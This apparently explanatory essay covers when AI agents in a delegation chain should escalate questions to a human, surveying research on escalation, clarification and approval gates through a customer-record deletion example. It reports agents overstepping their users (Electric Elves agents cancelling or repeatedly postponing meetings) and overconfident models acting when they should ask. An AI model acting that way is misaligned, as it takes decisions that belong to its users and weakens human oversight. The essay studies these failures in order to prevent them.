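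When a mistake could cause a very large loss, even asking the human isn't enough. If a wrong deletion would lose the company 1,000 hours, an answer that is right 98% of the time still leaves an expected loss of 20 hours. A backup would protect the company better than asking would. The expected loss is also an average over many jobs, and a small company might not survive a single 1,000-hour loss.

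Often the subagent can't estimate L because it doesn't know whether any invoices depend on the records. It could average over both possibilities. If there is a 90% chance of losing 20 minutes and a 10% chance of losing 600, the average is 78, which is above the limit of 43, so the question should go to the human. But an agent that never thinks of the invoices will estimate L at 20. The human's lost time is also a poor measure of a broken promise to a former customer, because the customer suffers the harm.

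### Leaving things alone

The subagent may not need to delete or archive anything yet. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, treats doing nothing as a third option beside acting and asking. His test system, LookOut, read the email that a user had open and estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. It could prepare an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or stay out of the way. Each option has a *utility*, a score for how good the outcome is, which depends on whether the user has the goal in question:

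expected utility = p × u(goal) + (1 − p) × u(no goal)

Here is an example with invented utilities.

| Option | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the appointment | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1 |

LookOut should then do nothing if p is below about 0.38, ask if it is between 0.38 and 0.78, and act if it is higher. The thresholds depend on the situation. For example, an unwanted appointment window is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, so LookOut should need a higher probability before acting.

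Horvitz also recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly when the system is uncertain. If LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week. The subagent could leave the inactive customers off Friday's mailing list and keep their records where they are, so the human can decide about the records next week. This is still a guess, since the human may want to write to these people, but it doesn't damage the table.

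LookOut's mistakes were visible to the user, who could close an unwanted calendar window in a second, but a wrong guess deep in a delegation chain may stay hidden for months. A developer who copied LookOut's thresholds would therefore let subagents act too readily.

### When the human does not reply

Everything so far assumes the human answers. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe what went wrong when people didn't. Their Electric Elves system gave researchers at the University of Southern California personal agents that rescheduled meetings, volunteered their users for presentations and ordered lunch.

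In an early version, each agent learned from its user's past choices when to decide for itself and when to ask. An agent that asked would wait indefinitely for a reply, while colleagues sat in a meeting room without knowing whether its user was coming. The developers then let agents act on their own after five minutes without a reply. When the time limit forced one agent to choose, it cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another, following a rule it had learned, postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

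Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a sequence of steps the agent plans in advance. H means the agent hands the decision to the human, A means the agent decides, and D means the agent changes the arrangements to allow more time, for instance by postponing a meeting. Under H(5)A, the human has five minutes to decide before the agent does. No strategy was best in every situation. A strategy's value depends on how good each party's decision is likely to be, how soon each is likely to decide, and how much harm waiting or postponing would do.

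The same reasoning helps the subagent when L is 600. Say there is a 60% chance that the human replies in time, and an unanswered question costs nothing. If the subagent falls back on its parent when no reply comes, the expected cost is

0.6 × 22 + 0.4 × 150.1 ≈ 73

If it can put off the removal until the human is back, at a cost of 15 minutes, the expected cost is

0.6 × 22 + 0.4 × (15 + 22) = 28

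When time runs out, falling back on the parent loses about 40% of the benefit of asking the human, while postponing the removal loses only about 5%. Postponing is better here because the mailing can go out without the removal.

The agents in Electric Elves ran around the clock for months and used this kind of planning to decide thousands of times whether to act or ask. The developers judged the results consistently sensible, though they were assessing their own system. Some users still wanted guarantees, for example that they would always make a particular decision themselves, so the developers added constraints that let users forbid or require certain actions.

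### Hard problems and questions for the top

Firms also have to decide which problems employees should pass upwards. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, models a firm in which matching each problem with someone who can solve it is hard. Production workers learn to handle the most common or easiest problems, and specialists deal with the rarer or harder ones. This saves the specialists' time for the problems that need them. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, survey later work and report that early evidence has confirmed many of the main implications of such models.

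The rule for the subagent is similar in that most questions should stay low in the chain and only a few should reach the human. But Garicano's specialists have knowledge that the workers lack, while the data agent may be a copy of its subagent with little extra information. If its answer, like the subagent's own guess, is right only 70% of the time, asking it achieves nothing. The subagent should then choose between guessing and asking the human, and asking is better when L is above about 36. The orchestrator that remembers the invoices is closer to one of Garicano's specialists.

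Difficulty is also a poor guide to which questions an agent should send up a delegation chain. Matching thousands of misspelled addresses is hard, but a subagent can do it without learning anything more about what the human wants. Choosing between deleting and archiving takes no expertise, but only the human may know the answer, so an agent that escalated only the problems it found hard would fail to ask many questions like this one.

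### An agent that sees only one reading

The main objection to all these calculations is that they rely on the agent's estimate of its own chance of being right. If the subagent reads "remove" as "delete" and doesn't notice another meaning, it puts that chance at 100%, so it calculates that asking has no value, however large L is.

Overconfidence does similar damage even when the agent sees both readings. Suppose the subagent is right 70% of the time but believes it is right 97% of the time. With an L of 600 minutes, it expects to lose 18 minutes by guessing and 22 by asking the human, so it guesses. The true expected loss from guessing is 180 minutes.

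DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured such errors in eight models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-9B. The models predicted human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, then chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate. The researchers inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. Models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Their average accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%, but their average confidence ranged from 76% to 97%.

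The models also differed in how much accuracy they required before acting. GPT-5-mini acted more often than it escalated once its accuracy passed about 53%, while the researchers estimated that Llama 3.3 70B would have escalated most decisions even with perfect accuracy. Neither size nor model family predicted these differences, so a developer has to test each model.

Training can correct how a model calculates whether to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to read its expected accuracy from the prompt and use it to calculate whether escalating was better than deciding itself. The model then chose correctly almost every time, even on a type of decision absent from its training. But when the prompt gave no accuracy figure, the model made one up, and it chose correctly about 84% of the time. A subagent deciding about customer records has no such figure either, because nobody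 has measured how often it guesses this person's wishes correctly.

Tang and colleagues tested whether agents can tell which questions matter. They paired many of the missing facts that changed the best plan with similar facts that made no difference. In the task with two vehicles, for example, an earlier return time for vehicle 1 changed the best plan, but one for vehicle 2 did not. Before submitting a first plan, the three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't.

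On most of the larger tasks, even this small preference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best model in the test, asked about 11 questions per task on those tasks but learned only 37% of the relevant facts. Across all the tasks, 58% of its first plans were impossible to carry out. The same model produced nearly optimal plans when it had every fact from the start, so planning ability wasn't the main obstacle.

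The test was stricter than many real conversations because the operator refused broad questions such as "any other constraints?", which a helpful human would try to answer. Still, an agent in a delegation chain has to justify interrupting the human, and these results suggest that it will often ask the wrong questions.

### Triggers fixed by type of action

Developers can respond to this objection by taking some of these decisions away from the agent. Horvitz let designers and users directly set the thresholds for acting and asking, and Electric Elves users could reserve decisions for themselves. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes software outside the model that requires approval for any action whose preset score for irreversibility, reach and data sensitivity is above a limit. An approval requirement for deletions would stop the subagent even if the data agent had written "delete"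 in the brief and the subagent saw nothing to ask about.

A developer still has to judge when the interruption is worthwhile, but can use the record of many past jobs instead of one agent's confidence. With an L of 600 and the human right 98% of the time, asking about every deletion pays if more than

0.02 + 10/600 ≈ 3.7%

of the deletions would otherwise be mistakes. The developer can estimate that percentage by showing a sample of past deletions to the people who gave the original tasks.

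Frequent triggers also have drawbacks. If routine prompts make the human careless, so that only 90% of the human's answers are right, the break-even error rate rises from 3.7% to 11.7%. In Muruaga's tests, the agents' task completion rate was 8.6 percentage points lower with the software's full set of checks than without it, even when a simulated human approved actions that only the approval rule had blocked. The approval rule was one of six checks, so it may account for little of that drop.

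Fixed triggers work best for a few kinds of action that can do serious harm, such as deleting records, paying money or emailing customers. They can't replace the agent's judgement elsewhere, because many harmful guesses don't involve an action that looks dangerous. When the subagent decides that a returned lamp doesn't count as an order, it only changes a condition in a query. No trigger would fire, and the question would reach the human only if an agent noticed the ambiguity.

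## Methods for getting the right questions to the human

When no approval rule covers a choice, such as how to count the returned lamp, the agents have to notice that their instructions leave it open, decide whether it is worth asking about, and get the question to someone who can answer it.

### Rating the request separately from the action

An agent that reports 60% confidence may have a hard job or an unclear request. It should work carefully in one case and ask in the other, but a single number doesn't show which applies. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the model give two numbers at every step:

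1. The model reasons about the goal, the latest observation and its record of earlier steps.
2. It rates the *request uncertainty*, u, and explains the rating. A 0 means the goal has one correct reading, 0.5 means the user probably has a preference they didn't state, and 1 means critical details are missing.
3. It proposes an action and rates its confidence that the action will bring the task closer to completion.
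4. If u is 0.5 or more, it asks for clarification instead of acting.
5. Both ratings stay in the record for later steps.

All of this happens in the prompt, so developers can use it with closed commercial models. Matsnev removed details, such as a product's colour, from half of a set of simulated shopping and household tasks, then tested five models on the full set. When an agent asked about an incomplete task, the software revealed the full goal instead of having a human or simulated user answer, so a badly worded question worked as well as a good one.

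The main score was F1, which combines precision (how often the agent was right to ask) and recall (the share of incomplete tasks it asked about). The method raised average F1 from 0.18 to 0.46 on shopping and from 0.39 to 0.68 on household tasks, compared with a prompt for a single confidence rating. But half the tasks were incomplete, so an agent that always asked would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.67. On shopping, only GLM-4.7 scored above 0.67, and GPT-5.1 had a recall of roughly 0.1.

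The extra ratings may also distract the model. Average success across all the tests fell from 28.6% to 27.0%, and Matsnev found failed runs in which the agent reasoned at length about whether the goal was clear and only briefly about what to do. The drop is small, and each agent tried each task only once, so some of it could be chance.

In a delegation chain, the subagent would rate the ambiguity of its brief. It might give "remove" a 0.5, but if another agent had changed the word to "delete" in the brief, it would give that a 0, even though the human never chose deletion. Including the human's original sentence in the brief would give the subagent a chance to notice the difference.

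*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues) also separates uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's predictions, but calculates it over the parameters of the agent's tools. For the customer job, this suggests giving the database tool one "remove" command with a required setting of "delete" or "archive". The subagent then has to fill in a value, which makes the choice harder to overlook.

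### Training a model to ask informative questions

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a small second model, the *clarifier*, which reads the conversation after each tool call and either asks the user a question or stays silent. Its training signal is how much each answer helps it predict what the user wanted.

Let G be the user's true goal, written out as L tokens, and let x be the conversation and tool results so far. If the clarifier asks Q and receives the answer A, its reward is

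R = (log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)) / L

If the answer makes a ten-token goal eight times as probable, the reward is ln 8 / 10 ≈ 0.21. Asking nothing earns 0, and a question whose answer only distracts can earn a negative reward. In training, the clarifier generates several questions for the same situation, and a simulated user answers each one. Training then makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The simulated user gives details only in reply to specific, relevant questions, because if it volunteered them, the clarifier could earn rewards with vague questions.

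Deng and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter clarifier on retail tasks from tau-bench, then tested it on other retail tasks and on airline tasks, again with a simulated user. The table shows averages for five agents.

| Clarifier | Retail success | Airline success | Questions per task | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 24.5% | 0 | 24.6 |
| Untrained model with 8 billion parameters | 21.9% | 24.0% | 2.6 | 25.6 |
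| Trained model with 1.7 billion parameters | 24.2% | 29.9% | 1.2 | 24.9 |

The trained clarifier asked half as many questions as the larger untrained one and got better results. But the gains are modest. The airline test had only 50 tasks, so a gain of 5.4 percentage points is fewer than three tasks per agent. Qwen3-8B, the weakest agent with a full comparison, averaged 15.4% success without questions, 17.8% with the trained clarifier and 18% when it had the full request from the start. Asking questions recovered nearly all the success lost to the unclear request, but the agent still failed more than four tasks in five.

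In a separate test, the researchers varied the maximum number of questions. Success rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell, perhaps because the extra exchanges cluttered the agent's context.

Training requires the user's true goal, which benchmarks supply but real users rarely write down. The reward also measures how informative an answer is, not how much loss it prevents. For example, asking how the human likes street names capitalised could earn a reward because the answer makes the goal more predictable, even though a wrong guess would do no harm.

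### Giving the question to a different agent

An agent writing code may not consider what its instructions leave out. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) therefore separates the search for missing information from the coding. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, its system solved 69.4% of software problems that had details removed, compared with 61.2% for a standard single agent. The system asked little about simple problems and more about complex ones. The abstract describes benchmark runs and mentions no human participants.

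The separation helped less in a later comparison. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to shorter programming tasks, with an extra agent that reviewed each proposed action and asked for clarification if needed. Averaged over four models, the two-agent design's F1 for finding the right questions was 27.3%, only two percentage points above that of a single agent told to ask or write code. The tasks and models differed from those of Edwards and Schuster, so the results don't conflict, but a second agent may miss the same ambiguities as the first.

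### Trying out both answers

Fang and colleagues' own method, CONTRA, comes closer to the value of information, because it checks whether an answer would change what the agent does. It generates many candidate questions, each with two plausible answers, and drops those that are irrelevant or already settled by the instructions. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other, then runs all six on the same inputs. An output counts for an answer if at least two of its three programs produce it, which reduces the influence of isolated bugs. CONTRA keeps the question only if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input. After each user reply, it checks which questions are still worth asking.

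The test used 419 incomplete tasks and 80 complete ones, with a limit of five questions. The benchmark lists the important questions for each task and their answers, and GPT-4o judged whether an agent's question matched one of them. CONTRA reached an average F1 of 41.2%, well above the other methods, but it found only 38% of the important questions. More than half the questions it asked matched nothing new on the list.

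The trial runs discard some good questions along with the bad. In a test with GPT-5-mini, leaving out the trial runs raised recall from 35% to 39% but lowered precision from 36% to 28%. Fang and colleagues caution that failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none.

This could happen with the customer records. The agents could delete the old customers in one copy of the table, archive them in another, and compare Friday's mailing lists. The lists would be identical, so the question would look pointless. The difference would appear only if someone also tried to open an old invoice, which an agent would have no reason to do if it didn't know about the invoices.

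### Checking each handoff

The methods described so far look for gaps in one agent's instructions. AgentAsk, by Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), instead examines every message one agent hands to another. At each handoff, a small model decides whether to let the message through or ask one of the agents a short question. The researchers had annotators examine 824 logs and sort the handoff errors into four types. The last column of the table comes from later tests of AgentAsk.

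| Type of error | Example from the customer job | Share of errors in the logs | Needed only one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Data gap*: a needed detail is missing | The brief omits that accounts uses old invoices | 29.1% | 82.5% |
| *Referential drift*: agents use a word for different things | One agent counts a customer who returned a lamp as inactive, another does not | 27.3% | 58.3% |
| *Signal corruption*: a wrong result passes as correct | A faulty query misses last month's orders | 36.8% | 75.4% |
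| *Capability gap*: the job went to an unsuitable agent | A data agent has to interpret the law on erasing records | 6.8% | 49.5% |

A handoff needed only one question if AgentAsk saw no reason to ask again. That doesn't guarantee that the answer was right.

The small model first learns from examples in which a stronger model chose when to ask, whom to ask and what to ask. Reinforcement learning then rewards questions that leave nothing unclear, penalises frequent asking, and gradually puts more weight on whether the whole task succeeds. Lin and colleagues added AgentAsk to four existing multi-agent systems and tested them on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. AgentAsk raised average accuracy by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points. GPT-5 in the same role raised it by 4.4 to 4.7 points, but was slower and more expensive. On one mathematics benchmark, GPT-5 added 29% to the running time,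 compared with 8% for AgentAsk.

Only agents answered AgentAsk's questions, so it can recover what another agent knows but not what the human never said. If the orchestrator left the remark about invoices out of its brief, a question at that handoff could recover it. At the next handoff, AgentAsk might ask the data agent what "remove" means and receive "delete". The task would then continue on the same guess, now explicit but still not approved by the human.

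### Which agent should question the user

In *MAC* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025), a system for booking travel and restaurants, agents question the user directly. A supervisor receives each request and passes it to one of five specialists, such as the hotel or restaurant agent. The knowledge a question requires determines which agent asks it. For example, the supervisor asks how many people are coming, which matters for any booking, while the restaurant agent asks which of three available Italian restaurants the user prefers, because only that agent can search the restaurant database.

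They tested this division on 1,000 dialogues with a user simulated by GPT-4o and ran each setup five times.

| Who may ask the user | Average success | Variation between runs (standard deviation) | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 53.7% | 0.9 | 6.5 |
| Specialists | 54.9% | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| Supervisor | 55.5% | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| Both | 58.4% | 2.1 | 4.9 |

Letting both levels ask gave the best results and the shortest conversations. The abstract reports a larger gain, from 54.5% to 62.3%, but those figures are the best of five runs. The gains from letting only one level ask are about as large as the variation between runs. In about 1% of cases, the agent and the simulated user got stuck repeating the same question and answer.

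This is the closest of these tests to the customer chain, and it supports letting the agent with the relevant findings take part in the questioning. But MAC has only one level of delegation, and its user was already in the conversation, so nobody had to stop work on a budget or learn about an unfamiliar subtask. The supervisor-only setup also didn't test relaying, because the specialists couldn't send the supervisor their questions.

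### Relaying a question or sending it directly

When a question goes up by relay, each parent can filter it, add information or combine it with other questions, but can also distort it. If the data agent and the orchestrator both rewrite the question on the way up and the answer on the way down, that makes four rewrites. If each keeps the meaning intact 95% of the time, the whole exchange survives in

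0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

of cases. The agents can avoid much of this loss by copying the original wording and adding notes beneath it.

If a subagent can ask the human directly, no agent in between can reword the question or quietly answer it in the human's place. But nothing filters the questions, so twenty subagents could interrupt the human twenty times, sometimes with questions the orchestrator could have answered. The orchestrator also may not see the human's reply, and could go on planning as if the records were gone.

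Combining a plain relay with a direct channel may work better than either alone. Each parent would pass the subagent's question up unchanged and could attach what it knows, and the orchestrator would decide when to show the question to the human. A parent could stop a question only by citing either an earlier statement from the human or a grant of authority. Every agent in the chain would then receive the human's reply word for word. This proposal follows from the arguments above, but none of the studies discussed here compared it with a plain relay or a direct channel.

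The parent also has to decide what to do with the answer. *Conversation vs prompt refinement in agent-to-agent coordination*, a design note that argues from principle and reports no experiment, describes two main options. The parent can pass the answer to the waiting subagent, which preserves the work done so far, or write it into a new brief for a fresh subagent, which avoids carrying over traces of the original misunderstanding. The case for continuing with the same subagent gets stronger as it completes more work. In the customer job, the subagent has already compiled the list, so it should receive the answer and continue.

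### What the question must contain

A good question names the possible readings of an instruction. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents' questions, includes the vague instruction to "organize" a list. It reports that a strong model asked whether this meant sorting and, if so, in which order. A weaker model first asked about the structure of the items and took three turns to reach the sorting order.

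Someone who has never seen the subtask needs more than the readings. They need to know which of their own requests led to the question, what the agent found, what each choice would cause, whether they can undo it, and what happens if they don't reply. A question that covers this for the customer records might read:

> You asked for clean customer records before Friday's mailing. The table includes 400 customers who have ordered nothing for two years. We can leave them off the mailing without changing their records. Do you also want us to remove their records from the table? We can archive them, which you can undo, or delete them permanently. The accounts team may need some of them to find old invoices. We'll leave the records where they are until you reply.

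This question takes perhaps half a minute to read. It also lets the human choose to change nothing, which "Delete or archive?" does not. The orchestrator has to supply the human's request and the remark about invoices, and the subagent has to supply the count, which is another reason to let parent agents add notes.

### Avoiding the stop

Agents can ask some questions before work begins. *SpecBench* (2026) describes a planning mode in Claude Code and Codex, in which the agent works out a specification with the developer before changing any code. It notes that benchmarks such as SWE-Bench don't measure this step. Experiments by Gulati and colleagues support getting answers early, at least about goals. But early questions miss anything that appears only in the data, as the database tasks in HiL-Bench showed.

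A subagent can also question its parent before starting. The design note on conversation and prompt refinement discusses a proposal for such "onboarding interviews". After the interview, the system makes several copies of the subagent, each with the whole interview in its context. If the two subagents that split the customer table by surname had been copied after the same interview, they would at least have started with the same explanation of "remove". This proposal is also untested.

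A brief that states the purpose of the task may make a question unnecessary. If the subagent knows that the human wants fewer emails to bounce, it can see that it doesn't need to remove anyone from the table. The brief should also list what the subagent may decide and copy any limits in full. The earlier experiment on handing over blocking conditions supports copying the limits. The evidence for stating the purpose is weaker, because Lan and colleagues tested fuller briefs only together with training.

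Where a gap remains, the agent can continue by taking the step that is easiest to undo. The earlier calculation favoured this in the archiving case, provided that someone notices a mistake. But agents can't be relied on to choose the safer step themselves. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports tests of Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on 69 families of unclear tasks in running software systems. Varying the signs of how much damage a mistake could do had only a weak effect on the agents' behaviour. Developers should therefore make the safer step the default in the tools, for example by having the ordinary "remove" command move records to an archive for 90 days.

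Agents can continue other work while a question is unanswered, as in the model by Wang and colleagues, but they have to know which steps depend on the answer. The data agent can safely correct addresses, but it shouldn't report a customer total that leaves out the 400.

### Assumption logs and whether anyone reads them

An assumption log lets the human review the agents' small choices in one sitting, which is far less disruptive than being interrupted for each one. Each entry should give the interpretation the agent chose, the alternative, what depends on the choice, and how to reverse it.

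| Instruction | Reading chosen | Alternative | What depends on it | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ordered nothing for two years" | A returned order counts as an order | Returned orders don't count | 12 customers stay on the mailing list | Rerun the query before Friday |
| "Correct addresses" | Use the address from the latest order | Use the address on the latest invoice | 31 addresses | Restore the old values from the backup |

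The human may not read a log at the end of a long report. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command in a prompt they had to answer, and a log may get even less attention.

How much this matters depends on the cost of a mistake that nobody notices. Suppose a guess is wrong 30% of the time, and a wrong guess costs 20 minutes if the human spots it in the log and 600 if they don't. If the human reads a share r of the entries carefully, the expected cost of guessing and logging is

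0.3 × (20r + 600(1 − r))

Guessing and logging the choice loses an average of 180 minutes if nobody reads the log, 93 if the human reads half of the entries, and 6 if they read them all. Asking the human loses 22 minutes with the earlier numbers, so logging is better only if the human reads more than about 91% of the entries, even ignoring the time it takes to read them. The agents should ask about choices like this one. If a wrong guess would lose 20 minutes whether or not anyone notices it, guessing loses an average of 6 minutes, and an unread log does little harm.

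Developers can make the human more likely to read the log by keeping it short, putting the entries with the largest possible losses first, and showing it before the deadline for changing its entries. They can also hold back a later step, such as sending the mailing, until the human has opened the log, although the human may open it without reading it.

An unread log still has some use. A person who finds a strange figure months later can trace it to a guess, and another agent can see that the fall in returns depends on what counted as an order. But the human hasn't approved an entry just by not objecting to it, so an agent shouldn't make a choice reserved for the human and then log it. The log will also lack any guesses that agents made without noticing.

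OpenAI and Vstorm both recommend that agents state their assumptions. The experiments described so far did not measure whether people read assumption logs or use them to catch mistakes, so the case for these logs rests on the argument above.

### Applying the methods to "delete or archive?"

Before starting, the orchestrator asks the human what the cleaning is for and learns that too many emails bounced last time. It puts this in the data agent's brief, along with the original request, the remark about invoices and a rule that only the human may approve a deletion. The data agent copies all of it to the subagent.

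The subagent finds 400 customers without a recent order. Since the purpose is a mailing with fewer bounces, it can leave these people off Friday's list and keep their records in place. The records then don't need a decision before Friday, so the question can wait while the data agent continues with the addresses. The orchestrator adds the background about invoices and the log entry about returned orders, and presents the question when the human next checks on the job.

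The human might reply, "Archive them, but keep anyone with an unpaid invoice." The orchestrator passes on those exact words, and the subagent checks for unpaid invoices before it moves anything.

Suppose instead that the data agent drops the rule and writes "delete inactive customers". The subagent's brief is now clear, so rating its uncertainty about the request won't help. AgentAsk might flag the missing rule at the handoff, but it could also accept the data agent's explanation. The dependable safeguard is still a database tool that blocks deletion without the human's approval. The approval request should include the human's original words and the option to archive.
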